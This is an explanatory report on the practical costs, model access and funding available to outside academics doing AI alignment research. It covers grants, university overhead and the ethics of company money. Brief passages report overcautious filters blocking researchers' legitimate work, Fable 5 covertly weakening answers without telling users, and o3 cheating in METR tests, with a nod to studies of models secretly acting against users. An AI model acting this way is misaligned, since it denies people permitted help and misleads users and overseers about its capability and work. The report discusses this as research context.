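Human studies are also expensive. One of the 17 people Bo and colleagues interviewed had designed a neuroscience study of people working with AI, estimated to cost $300,000, but could not run it after losing a grant. Another interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. Each figure is one person's estimate, and the lower one almost certainly leaves out salaries. The Alignment Journal's founders put the full cost of a typical American research paper at $50,000 to $200,000, so the real difference is probably far smaller than 300 to 1, but a psychologist still has to raise the money before starting.

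This fits the survey, in which respondents rated time and money as far bigger obstacles to human studies than effects on careers. Effects on publications also scored low, at 1.0 out of 4. One interviewee's colleague, who was running large experiments with people, wanted to go back to benchmarks because a few months' work gives a good result "and then it's done". An employer who counts papers would encourage the same choice. A psychologist who persists can at least send the study to a psychology journal, where referees will accept the method without question, but will then have to persuade alignment researchers to read it.

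## How much can be done without a frontier company's computers and models?

A researcher can do a good deal of alignment work without any AI model, and much of the rest for between a hundred and a few thousand dollars. The main exceptions are studies of unreleased models, of how companies train their models, and of what people use those models for. The rough costs here exclude salaries.

| What the work needs | Example | Cost in 2026 | What stays out of reach |
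|---|---|---|---|
| No model | Mechanism design for sandbagging | Almost nothing | Evidence about real systems |
| Paid access to a public model | Testing whether an AI purchasing agent keeps to its budget | $100 to $20,000 | The network's inner activity and most of its training |
| An open-weight model on rented chips | Probing a network for signs that it is deceiving the user | $300 to $5,000 for 100 hours | The best closed models and, usually, the training data |
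| A company's internal systems | Apollo Research's safety pilot at OpenAI | No public price; six researchers for four months | Whatever the company won't share |

### Theory

Bergemann, Koh and Morris didn't need an AI system to work out when a test does no better than a single spending cap, and a philosopher doesn't need one to define honesty. But theory can't establish whether more capable systems are more biased, so someone has to run experiments.

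Theorists may still want AI models as assistants. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from June 2026, distinguishes between using models to speed up research and studying the models themselves. A number theorist who wants help with a proof needs the strongest model available but not its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A neuroscientist who wants to look inside a network needs the weights, though perhaps not those of the strongest model. The number theorist's needs are cheaper to meet, and OpenAI is offering free ChatGPT access to up to 100,000 academics, according to R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*.

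### Paying for a public model

Companies usually sell access to closed models by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output. These prices are 20% lower than the previous version's (Franzen, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

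An economist who wants to know whether an AI purchasing agent keeps to its budget might try 40 versions of the instructions 50 times each. If the agent reads 2,000 tokens and writes 1,000 in each run, the 2,000 runs cost $112 in total. If it has to work through long files, reading a million tokens and writing 50,000 in each run, the experiment costs $20,000, or $10 per run, before any discount for repeated text.

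Extra runs are worth paying for because they make the results more precise. METR ran each prompt wording 20 times, for example, which gives o3's cheating rate of 80% a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. With 200 runs, the margin would fall to about 6 points.

The economist would see what the agent wrote, but not the activity inside the network that produced it. An agent might have stayed within budget because it recognised that it was being tested, and its answer might not mention this. The economist also couldn't trace the behaviour to a particular stage of training. Some companies let customers train a model further without seeing its weights. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) lists a public service of this kind from OpenAI.

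### Running an open-weight model

With an open-weight model, a researcher can record the network's activity, change that activity during a calculation, or retrain the model and observe the effects. A cognitive scientist could train a probe on statements the model treats as true and false, then check whether the probe detects lies on a new subject.

The cost depends mainly on the size of the model. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and fits on a single chip. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, 100 hours would cost $300. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which fill fourteen 80-gigabyte chips even at one byte each. Providers usually rent out such chips in groups of eight, so a researcher would need sixteen, at $4,800 for the same 100 hours. Retraining the whole model would take several times as much memory, but a researcher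 can avoid most of the increase by training a small added component instead.

Open-weight models are somewhat weaker than the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days, by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on a common index. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind, which matters to anyone whose university or funder won't allow Chinese models. Earlier open-weight models also lagged. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025.

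Other methods give similar results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, and cites an average of four months from the research group Epoch AI. A lag of three or four months is short by academic standards, since many journals take longer to review a paper.

But two models with equal scores can behave differently when they have a chance to cheat, because their developers trained them differently. A study of Kimi's honesty is therefore only indirect evidence about Claude's. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

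Developers who release a model's weights usually don't release its training data. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open-weight models from fully open ones, such as Pythia and OLMo, whose developers also release the training data and code. A linguist who wants to know whether a model learned a pattern from its original training text or from later fine-tuning needs a fully open model.

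Some outsiders need to train their own networks because they can't test their ideas by sending questions to a finished model. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli plan to test their physics-based training method "at meaningful scale", according to UK AISI. They will also study whether it can steer a network towards complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones.

### What only the companies have

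Companies hold records of how people use their models, which many social scientists would like to study. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a pilot in which three groups each analysed about 250,000 conversations. The groups were a Stanford group that studies language technology, an Oxford lab that studies how people process information, and METR. The Oxford lab is examining how users' feelings relate to the model's behaviour. The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations involved handing over work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves.

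None of the groups could read the conversations. They wrote questions, such as what kind of guidance the user wanted, Claude answered each one for every conversation, and the researchers saw only categories and percentages. A badly worded question could put conversations in the wrong category without anyone noticing. The groups practised on a public collection of chats, but its users were more casual than Claude's, so some questions that had worked there gave misleading results when applied to Claude's conversations. A survey methodologist would recognise this problem and might be good at fixing it.

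Anthropic could object to the findings only on grounds of privacy, misuse, confidential information or accuracy. It has released the combined data for others to use. The company invites researchers to register interest, but it found the pilot slow and expensive to run and hasn't decided how far to expand it.

Outsiders have had more trouble studying how companies train and monitor their models. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Huo, 2026) reported in November that the resulting pilot looked much more restrictive. Apollo Research had planned to send six people for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models could secretly act against users. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) quotes Alex Meinke,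 Apollo's head of research, as saying OpenAI had narrowed the work to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI says Apollo will get models, training records, monitoring information, staff support and computing power.

Government bodies can't always get access to frontier models either. Anthropic didn't give Britain's AI Security Institute its Mythos 5.1 model to test before release, although similar American organisations received it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A university researcher, such as a professor of psychology at Leeds, therefore can't count on access.

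### Blocked questions and vanished models

Even a publicly available commercial model may not answer a researcher's questions. Anthropic explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations working in those areas can apply for access to Mythos. One commenter on *Model access for third-parties* knew of no equivalent programme for people whose questions trigger the safeguards on AI research.

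The post's author had expected safeguards to cause little trouble, having seen no complaints from outside safety researchers. Several then complained in the comments. One said that cybersecurity filters were a "huge issue" for research on keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control. Another, who does conceptual work at the research group Forethought, was blocked fairly often in about five days of using Fable, mostly while reviewing documents. A third was blocked after asking about a claim that the human brain is "undertrained", a question a neuroscientist might well ask too. These are a few people's experiences of a new model, and Anthropic said at the time that it was working to reduce false alarms.

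When Fable 5 came out on 9 June, it also gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about advanced AI development without telling the user. An experimenter would notice a refusal, but one who didn't know about these limits could have mistaken a weakened answer for the best the model could do. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible after a backlash. The company had estimated that they would affect 0.03% of traffic, but the share would probably be higher among people who study how to train AI safely.

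Three days after the release, the White House ordered a ban on foreign nationals using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). By 1 July they were back with a new filter (Poireault, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, 2026). A researcher who had begun an experiment on 10 June would have had to finish it on a slightly different system.

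Companies also retire models for ordinary commercial reasons. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a programming model that many academic papers had relied on. After researchers protested, it let them apply to keep using the model. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommended stable, clearly labelled versions, and a "safe harbour" to protect researchers who test models responsibly. Such protection matters because a psychologist who studies how a model responds to threats may send messages that look like abuse. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* says that the company's usage policy still applies to researchers, and that they can appeal if they think a suspension was a mistake.

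A company's rules on data can also be an obstacle. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* mentions a rule that Anthropic keeps data from Fable for 30 days, which a university ethics board might not accept for interviews with patients. With a downloaded open-weight model, the patients' words can stay on the university's own machines. The model will also be the same in ten years.

### Credits, fellowships and public computers

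OpenAI gives researchers up to $1,000 of credit, valid for a year, to spend on its public models. Applicants must live in a supported country and either have an active affiliation with a university or other research organisation or work for a non-profit that does research. They don't have to be computer scientists. However, OpenAI particularly encourages early-stage researchers and people with few resources to apply, and not many full professors fit either description. OpenAI reviews applications every three months and takes another four to six weeks to pay out, so someone who just misses a review could wait more than four months. Researchers who change universities have to apply again.

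Anthropic's scheme is for safety and alignment research and excludes unreleased models. It also offered $1,000, and sometimes more, when the Future of Life Institute compared companies in 2025. Either $1,000 grant would cover the economist's short budget experiment almost nine times, but only 100 runs of the long one.

Fellowships provide much more computing. Granted AI, a website about grants, puts the computing budget of an Anthropic fellowship at roughly $60,000 over four months, which would keep about seven chips running day and night at $3 an hour each. Fellows need no doctorate, publications or experience in machine learning, and some have come from physics and mathematics. They must be good at programming in Python, however, so a physicist on sabbatical might qualify but most historians would not.

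OpenAI has a fellowship too, with a stipend, computing support and a desk in Berkeley for those who want one. Its priorities include ethics and privacy as well as technical subjects. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*, fellows get no access to the company's internal systems. Grants from the British government's Alignment Project also covered computing.

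Public schemes provide computing time directly. The US National Science Foundation's National AI Research Resource, launched as a pilot in January 2024, offers it to US-based researchers and educators in any discipline. Safe and trustworthy AI was one of its first themes, but the first round supported only 35 projects. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, has about 5,400 chips shared among all its users, roughly a twentieth of the number used to train one frontier model in 2025. That is ample for studying an open-weight model, but an outsider may need a colleague who knows how to run jobs on a supercomputer.

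### Is outside work irrelevant?

David Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry if they want to study the most advanced models. For some questions they are right. Certifying that a new OpenAI model is safe, for example, requires examining that model. Bucknall and Trager found in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* that some researchers had dropped projects because they couldn't get the access they needed.

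But some employees told Transformer that access is uneven inside the companies too. A commenter on the June post expected the leading company to restrict its best model to an ever smaller group of its own staff. The commenter thought most good safety work would have to happen outside that company anyway, because most safety researchers will work elsewhere.

Many alignment questions are about methods that several developers use. One example is whether punishing a model for cheating teaches it to hide the cheating. If a researcher finds the same pattern in open-weight models from four companies, the pattern probably isn't a quirk of one model, and staff at a fifth company can check for it in their own. Other questions are mainly about people, and a psychologist doesn't need the newest assistant to study how supervisors check an assistant's work.

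Working outside a frontier company could become a greater disadvantage if AI does more of the research. The June post uses a forecast in which AI makes software research 2.8 times as fast in June 2028 and 84 times as fast by February 2029. Outsiders whose models were three months behind would work twice as fast in 2028 and nine times as fast in 2029, so insiders would go from being 1.4 times as fast as outsiders to more than nine times as fast. The author warns that these figures probably exaggerate the gap, because outsiders will concentrate on work that AI speeds up less than software. Such a gap would hurt a mathematician who relies on AI for proofs more than a sociologist who spends most of the year interviewing people.

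## Do philanthropic grants fit the way universities are funded?

An outside researcher can often run alignment experiments on a few hundred dollars of computing power, but a postdoc or a doctoral student costs far more. Philanthropic grants can pay for both, though they fit awkwardly into university budgets. The main alignment funders rarely commit money for more than three years, while a doctorate takes four or five. These funders also usually pay much less towards buildings and administration than the American government does.

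### How a research group gets its money

Most American professors get a salary for nine months of the year and can pay themselves for two or three summer months from a grant. A professor who earns $180,000 for nine months would charge the grant $40,000 for two summer months, plus benefits. A grant can also buy the professor out of teaching a course by paying for the department to hire somebody else, but the department needs to know months ahead.

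Most postdocs are paid from grants. Supporting a doctoral student means paying a stipend, health insurance and often tuition, and many departments promise each student about five years of support. Mathematics and economics students can earn much of this by teaching, so their supervisors may not need a grant. In laboratory sciences, the supervisor's grants usually cover these costs, and the funding has to continue without a gap from one grant to the next.

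Indirect costs, also called overhead, are the share of a grant that pays a university for buildings, administration and compliance. Each American university negotiates an overhead rate with the federal government, set as a percentage of a project's direct costs. According to NEA's *Capped Costs, Increasing Pressures* (2025), the administrative part of the rate has been fixed at 26% since the 1990s, but the facilities part varies by university, and some total rates exceed 60%. NIH (2025), the main American funder of medical research, reports that its 2023 grants paid about $26 billion in direct costs and $9 billion in overhead, or 35 cents of overhead for each dollar of direct costs.

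British universities use full economic costing instead. They add up the cost of everything a project uses, including part of the professor's salary and a charge for buildings and administration that depends mainly on how much time researchers will spend on the project. The national research councils normally pay 80% of the total, and the university covers the rest.

### A gap of $135,000

Suppose a cognitive scientist at an American university wants to study how people supervise AI systems. The project has direct costs of $300,000, and the university's negotiated overhead rate is 55%, so a federal grant would add $165,000 for overhead. A foundation that caps overhead at 10% of direct costs would add $30,000, so the university would have to cover the other $135,000 or get the researcher to change the budget.

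The real gap is often smaller because universities usually don't apply the federal rate to expensive equipment, tuition, scholarships or most of the money they pass on to other institutions. If $60,000 of the $300,000 pays for tuition and a server, the federal overhead falls to $132,000 and the gap to $102,000. For AI research, this means that $60,000 of rented cloud computing usually adds $33,000 in overhead that a $60,000 server would not, although some universities exempt cloud computing.

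Universities also charge foundations less for indirect costs than they charge the government. Under Harvard FAS's *Indirect Costs*, a pilot policy that began in November 2025, Harvard's arts, sciences and engineering faculties expect at least 15% from foundations and other non-profits. For the $300,000 study that would be $45,000, so a 10% cap would leave Harvard $15,000 short. The professor could cover this by charging the grant for rent, clerical work or salary that Harvard would otherwise have paid. The professor could also use discretionary funds, and in rare cases Harvard grants a waiver. Sabbatical fellowships are exempt, which helps a senior professor who wants to try alignment for a year.

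Company money is harder to use, because Harvard expects industry sponsors to pay overhead of at least 68.5%. OpenAI's *Indirect costs / overhead policy*, from an earlier grant programme, capped overhead at 10%, as many foundations do. If Harvard treated such a grant as industry funding, the professor would have to find $175,500 to cover the difference for the same study.

A funder can avoid some arguments by publishing its limit on overhead. St. Cloud State University's *Application and Calculation* allows a lower overhead rate only if the funder has put it in writing and applies it to every proposal, so a programme officer's request for a discount is not enough.

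### Who should pay for the building?

With $3 million, a foundation could fund nine $300,000 studies at 10% overhead but only six at 55%. The university would need its library and lecture halls anyway, and a negotiated rate is an average, so a philosopher who needs a desk is charged the same percentage as a chemist who needs fume hoods. The National Science Foundation made a similar case when it announced its own cap on overhead in 2025, saying it wanted more of its money to go directly to research. Some effective altruists would add that a donation can do more good elsewhere than in a university's general budget.

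Universities reply that the costs are real and somebody has to pay them. An ethics board has to review the cognitive scientist's study whoever funds it. Universities are already the second-largest funder of academic research, as NEA points out, and Harvard FAS complains that unpaid overhead takes money from other priorities. Some foundations now agree. The Ford Foundation admitted that its 10% rate fell short and that it had been one of the "willing participants in this charade". The MacArthur Foundation's *Indirect Cost Policy* draws on a study of more than 130,000 American non-profits that examined how much overhead financially healthy organisations have.

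For a single theorist, 10% overhead probably covers the extra cost to the university. It may not cover a psychologist's laboratory, and if alignment research grew enough to fill a floor of a building, the university would need more space. Professors can rarely check the figures. Good Science Project's *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Indirect Costs* blames both universities and the government for making overhead hard to understand, and notes that some researchers see it as an unfair tax on grants they won.

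### What the main alignment funders offer

Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits universities' overhead to 10% of direct costs. The lead university also can't charge overhead on money it passes to a partner, which matters to an economist who needs a machine learning colleague at another institution.

Schmidt Sciences, a foundation backed by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, pays no overhead unless it agrees to in writing, according to its *FAQs*. Its AI safety programme does pay overhead, but the *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) limits it to 10% of the total award, which is slightly more than 10% of direct costs.

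The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn to make, and he expected to give $20 million to $40 million through its 2026 rounds. An earlier application form, the *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, asked charities with at least 100 employees to keep overhead to 15% of the total.

The British government's Alignment Project covered all eligible costs. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* let applicants claim 20% of labour costs as overhead with no further paperwork, or calculate a different figure and have officials review it. The second option could give a university much more overhead funding.

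The table applies these rules to the $300,000 study, assuming that $200,000 of it is pay.

| Funder | Overhead on $300,000 | Usual size and length | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 technical safety call | $30,000 | $50,000 to $5m; projects of 6 months to 2 years | 2 weeks for a first reply, then about 2 months from the full proposal |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | About $33,000 | Up to $1m, or $1m to $5m and above; 1 to 3 years | May deadline, summer decision |
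| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 | About $53,000 under the earlier form | At least 1 year under the earlier form | 6 to 8 months for a full round |
| UK AISI, Alignment Project, 2025 | $40,000, or a calculated figure | £50,000 to £1m; 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 if AISI paid directly | 8 to 10 weeks from the first deadline |

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* invited people who had "barely thought about" the topics to apply, and asked for only 300 words at first. But most of its 21 research areas needed machine learning skills, and it set a high bar for conceptual work, the kind a philosopher might be best placed to do. It offered start-up money for new academic laboratories only to new faculty members and people looking for a faculty job.

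Schmidt Sciences prefers joint proposals from several laboratories, so an outsider could join as a partner. But for its larger grants, it gives priority to projects that are a main focus for the lead researcher. A physicist who wants to keep half a group working on physics could not promise that. The Alignment Project would not pay for training because UK AISI expected teams to have the necessary skills already, so an economist could use the grant to hire someone who knew machine learning but not to take a course in it.

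### Short grants and long commitments

If a doctoral student costs $80,000 a year for five years, the doctorate costs $400,000. A two-year grant covers $160,000, and the professor or department must find the other $240,000. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says that the programme's grants could support doctoral students during a project but were not meant to cover a full four-year doctorate.

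Even a three-year award may guarantee only one year of funding. Schmidt Sciences funds long projects through a series of annual gifts or grants, and warns that later years are "not assured". An applicant pointed out that this would allow only one-year contracts for postdocs. In response, the foundation offered to pay several years in advance where a university must have the money before it can advertise a post, as in France. The offer may not cover universities that could advertise without the money but prefer not to.

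The foundation argues that annual payments let it respond to changing conditions. This is reasonable in AI, where a five-year plan written in 2021 would not have anticipated ChatGPT. Short grants also suit a senior academic who wants to try alignment before committing to it, since they can cover a summer's salary, a release from teaching or a year of a postdoc's time. They are much less suitable for moving a whole laboratory into alignment research.

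Researchers can't spend grant money on a postdoc until they have hired one. The Alignment Project planned to announce its decisions in November 2025 and wanted projects to begin within about two weeks of signing. One applicant objected that this left no time to recruit. UK AISI replied that applicants could build recruitment into their timetables and, if necessary, start later. A professor who needs teaching release would face the same problem, because most departments have already assigned spring courses by late November.

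Grants can also tie researchers to an employer. If the lead researcher on an Alignment Project grant changes university, the funding agreement ends. American federal agencies often let a grant move if both universities agree.

### When the contract office is slower than the funder

A professor usually cannot accept a grant alone. The university's contract office checks the budget, ownership of inventions, publication rights and liability, and its lawyers may want to change the wording. UK AISI advised applicants to talk to their research offices early, though they could send a first proposal before getting approval. Its funding terms were typically not negotiable, which saves time if the university's lawyers can accept them but may otherwise leave the professor without a grant.

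The Alignment Project also normally paid monthly in arrears, after researchers reported on their progress. A large university can pay salaries while it waits, but a small institute may struggle.

Schmidt Sciences tries to avoid some of the paperwork by making gifts, which need only a simple letter. Universities may still charge overhead on gifts. Harvard charges at least 15% on spending from gifts, except for direct support for students, and generally refuses gifts that forbid the charge.

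Funders cause delays too. Schmidt Sciences may take up to 90 days to establish that a university outside the United States is equivalent to an American charity. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) says charities typically get their money within about 20 working days of approval, but that further checks can add one to three months.

Universities sometimes hold an internal competition to decide who may apply for a grant. USC's *Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) S-Process Grant* invited professors to compete for the university's single application in 2025, with a deadline five weeks before the fund's. The fund's 2026 rules allow several applications from one university if they come from distinct laboratories or projects.

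### Going round the university

A grant paid directly to a researcher avoids overhead and the contract office. Coefficient Giving has funded individuals as well as institutions, according to Transformer. The other three funders pay organisations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund requires an independent researcher to find a charity to receive the money, and the Alignment Project sometimes matched unaffiliated researchers with a host.

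A grant paid directly to a researcher works best for a theorist who wants to spend a summer or an unpaid leave on alignment. The tax authorities may treat the grant as personal income, and many universities limit how much outside work their staff can do. The grant doesn't give the researcher the right to use a university laboratory, and the university may not let a doctoral student work on the project. An experimental psychologist would still need an ethics board to approve their study.

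Direct grants may also do little for promotion. In many medical and laboratory departments, a large federal grant is nearly required for tenure, partly because it shows that other scientists thought the proposal was good. A promotion committee may not know how Coefficient Giving's staff reached their decision, and a personal grant might not appear in the university's records of research income. Research income also counts in Britain's national assessment of university departments. Nobody seems to have compared how committees treat $1 million from the National Science Foundation and $1 million from an alignment donor. Any difference should matter more to an associate professor of biology than to a full professor of philosophy, whose colleagues rarely win large grants from anyone.

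### What changed in Washington

In February 2025 NIH announced that it would cap overhead at 15%, and the Departments of Energy and Defense and the National Science Foundation later announced caps of their own. Under a 15% cap, a federal grant for the cognitive scientist's $300,000 study would have brought the university $45,000 in overhead instead of $165,000. A foundation with a 10% cap would have paid $30,000, only $15,000 less than the federal grant, even though it was paying no more than before.

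Courts blocked all four caps. APLU's *First Circuit Court of Appeals Upholds Block on NIH Cuts* (2026) reports that the court ruled in January that NIH's cap violated both an act of Congress and the health department's regulations. In April the Trump administration let the deadline for a Supreme Court appeal pass and dropped its appeals in the other cases, according to FABBS's *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case* (2026). Negotiated rates did not change in 2025, so the $135,000 gap remains.

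The gap between what the federal government and foundations pay for overhead could shrink or grow. The president's 2027 budget request again included a 15% cap on federal overhead payments. University associations want Congress to adopt the FAIR model instead, which would account for the real costs of research more precisely. Science's *U.S. academics call for reforms in research overhead payments* (2025) notes that the associations' proposals would give universities a chance to recover all the money they feel they are owed. If the associations succeeded, foundations might look even less generous by comparison.

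Federal money has also become less dependable. Agencies cancelled thousands of grants in 2025, though courts restored some. A rule proposed in 2026 would give political appointees more power over grants, and the White House could not finalise it before mid-December (Knott, 2026, *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules*). Harvard objected that the rule would politicise funding (Sweet, 2026, *University opposes changes to federal-grant guidelines*). McLean (2026) reports warnings that it would undercut peer review, in *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say*.

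A professor who fears that officials will cancel a five-year federal grant has less reason to avoid a foundation that commits money only one year at a time. But a university that has lost federal money is less able to make up the difference when a grant doesn't cover its overhead. There seems to be no evidence yet on which effect is stronger.

The difference in overhead rates matters most to scientists who could win a federal grant in their home field. American agencies have shown limited interest in alignment, so a biologist who moves half a laboratory into it may replace grants that pay the university 55% overhead with grants that pay 10%, and the dean will notice the lost income. A philosopher who has never had a large grant gives up no federal overhead, and the department may be very happy with a $30,000 grant.

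## Is it right to take money from AI companies or effective-altruist donors?

Many academics can accept this money with a clear conscience if they choose the research question, can publish any result and don't depend on a second grant. But someone who thinks OpenAI should not be building more powerful models may not want its money on any terms, and will have stronger reasons not to work there.

### Five objections

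| Objection | When an AI company pays | When an effective-altruist donor pays |
|---|---|---|
| The funder steers which questions researchers ask | Applies: money goes to problems whose solutions developers can use | Applies: money goes to the risks the donor fears most |
| Results favour the funder | Applies most to tests of the company's own models | Applies less, but a donor who expects catastrophe may prefer alarming results |
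| The academic's name lends the funder legitimacy | Applies | Applies, especially after a scandal |
| Safety work helps a company sell or advance its models | Applies | Applies if companies can use the published results |
| The money is tainted, or someone may reclaim it | Tainted for people who think the business itself is wrong | Depends on how the donor got rich |

The two kinds of funder overlap. In 2021, Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round, and Eric Schmidt and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, also invested. Their fortunes now fund alignment research. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth still depends heavily on AI. In September, Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the next wave of safety philanthropy depended on two AI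 companies' stock market listings, and Anthropic has since gone public. A professor who refuses a company's money but accepts a donor's may therefore be paid from the same profits.

Funders can legitimately steer research, as a cancer charity does when it decides what to fund. Steering does harm when nobody will pay for the questions that funders would rather avoid. *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* (Douglas, 2026) argues that people in AI safety put too much effort into cooperating with the companies and too little into public pressure on them. According to Douglas, Coefficient Giving has never directly funded campaigns to pause AI, and one of its largest early grants bought a seat on OpenAI's board. Douglas has also heard people worry about antagonising Anthropic. These are one critic's observations, but a political scientist who wants to study how to restrain AI companies could reasonably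 ask a funder what critical work it has funded.

### Lessons from tobacco and medicine

In 1954 American tobacco companies promised to support research on smoking and health. By 1986 their research council boasted of more than $130 million in grants and nearly 2,600 papers. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) recounts that most of the council's money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The people in charge of the grants, often lawyers, turned down proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive. They preferred studies of other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. Much of the research was good, which made it more useful to the companies. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools the council had supported.

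Abdalla and Abdalla argue that technology companies' money distorts AI research in similar ways, whether or not the companies intend it. They looked up computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had at some point received a grant or award from a large technology company. Among professors who had published on AI ethics, 19 out of 33 (58%) had.

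The share among all AI professors was also 58% (48 out of 83), so the higher figure doesn't show that companies court their potential critics. The count also treats a small award from long ago the same as a laboratory's main income, and it doesn't compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded professors. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that they can't prove the companies intended to influence academics. The tobacco companies' intentions became clear only when lawsuits exposed their internal documents.

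In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined earlier studies for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. They found that studies of drugs and devices were 27% more likely to report favourable results, and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions, if the manufacturer had sponsored them. The sponsored studies were no worse by the usual measures of quality. A sponsor can run a careful trial and still get the answer it wants by comparing its drug with a weak competitor.

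Industry funding can also leave unfavorable results unpublished. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues checked whether and how journals had reported 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Journals had published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA considered positive. Of the other 36, 22 were unpublished, 11 were published in a way that made them look positive, and only three were published as negative.

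A company-funded evaluation of the company's own model is the closest equivalent in AI safety to an industry-funded drug trial. Evaluators could protect their independence as medical researchers now do, by registering their plans in advance and insisting on the right to publish. In theoretical work, a sponsor can't change whether a theorem is true, but a theorist may choose assumptions that suit the sponsor.

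Evidence from AI research is more about which topics get studied than what the studies find. In 2025 Ilan Strauss and colleagues examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five leading companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and paid less attention to problems that arise in use, such as bias. This fits the worry that funders steer research, but the study compares researchers by employer, so it can't show how a company grant affects a university researcher's work.

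Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers the suspicion that extinction warnings are company hype by arguing that experts without company ties are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. People clearly don't need company money to hold that belief. But AI Impacts, which ran the survey, has had effective-altruist funding, and the survey can't show whether professors with company grants criticise the companies less.

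### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, one of effective altruism's best-known donors, ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In February 2022 its charitable arm launched the Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion. AI safety was one of the fund's main priorities. By the end of June it had reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. In September, in an unusual attempt by a donor to correct its own bias, it offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its views on AI.

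FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, after it could not pay all the customers who tried to withdraw their deposits. The fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that the fund probably could not honour many of its grants. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

Researchers who had been promised grants but not paid had to look for other funding, including any who had already given up a job or hired an assistant. Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply for replacement money, but didn't guarantee it. FTX's new managers asked recipients who had been paid to return the money and warned that they might sue. American bankruptcy law allows claims on some payments made up to two years before a bankruptcy filing, and state laws can cover earlier payments. Someone who had spent a grant on a year's living costs could not easily repay it.

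Effective Ventures, the charity behind several effective-altruist organisations, eventually agreed to pay about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX in 2022. The Alignment Research Center announced soon after the collapse that it would return its $1.25 million because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors, regardless of the law. Nobody seems to have added up what individual researchers lost. A professor whose grant went through a university would have had some protection, since the university is normally the legal recipient, but the department might have had to cover a postdoc's salary.

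A donor's fortune can disappear in a market crash as well as through fraud. Before Anthropic went public, Chen asked people who knew the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value within two years. One replied that Claude's estimate was 10% and that their own guess would have been higher. A crash wouldn't normally lead alignment funders to reclaim past grants, but several might cut new ones at the same time, so a professor supported by three of them could lose all three sources of funding.

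### Do better terms solve the problem?

The British government's Alignment Project tries to separate the funders from the choice of research. OpenAI contributed £5.6m, about a fifth of the £27m total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are also partners. UK AISI drew up the research agenda and the shortlist, then expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. This leaves a company much less room to influence which projects get funded than if it ran the programme itself. The separation would be stronger if the reviewers had no ties to the contributors, and applicants could ask about that.

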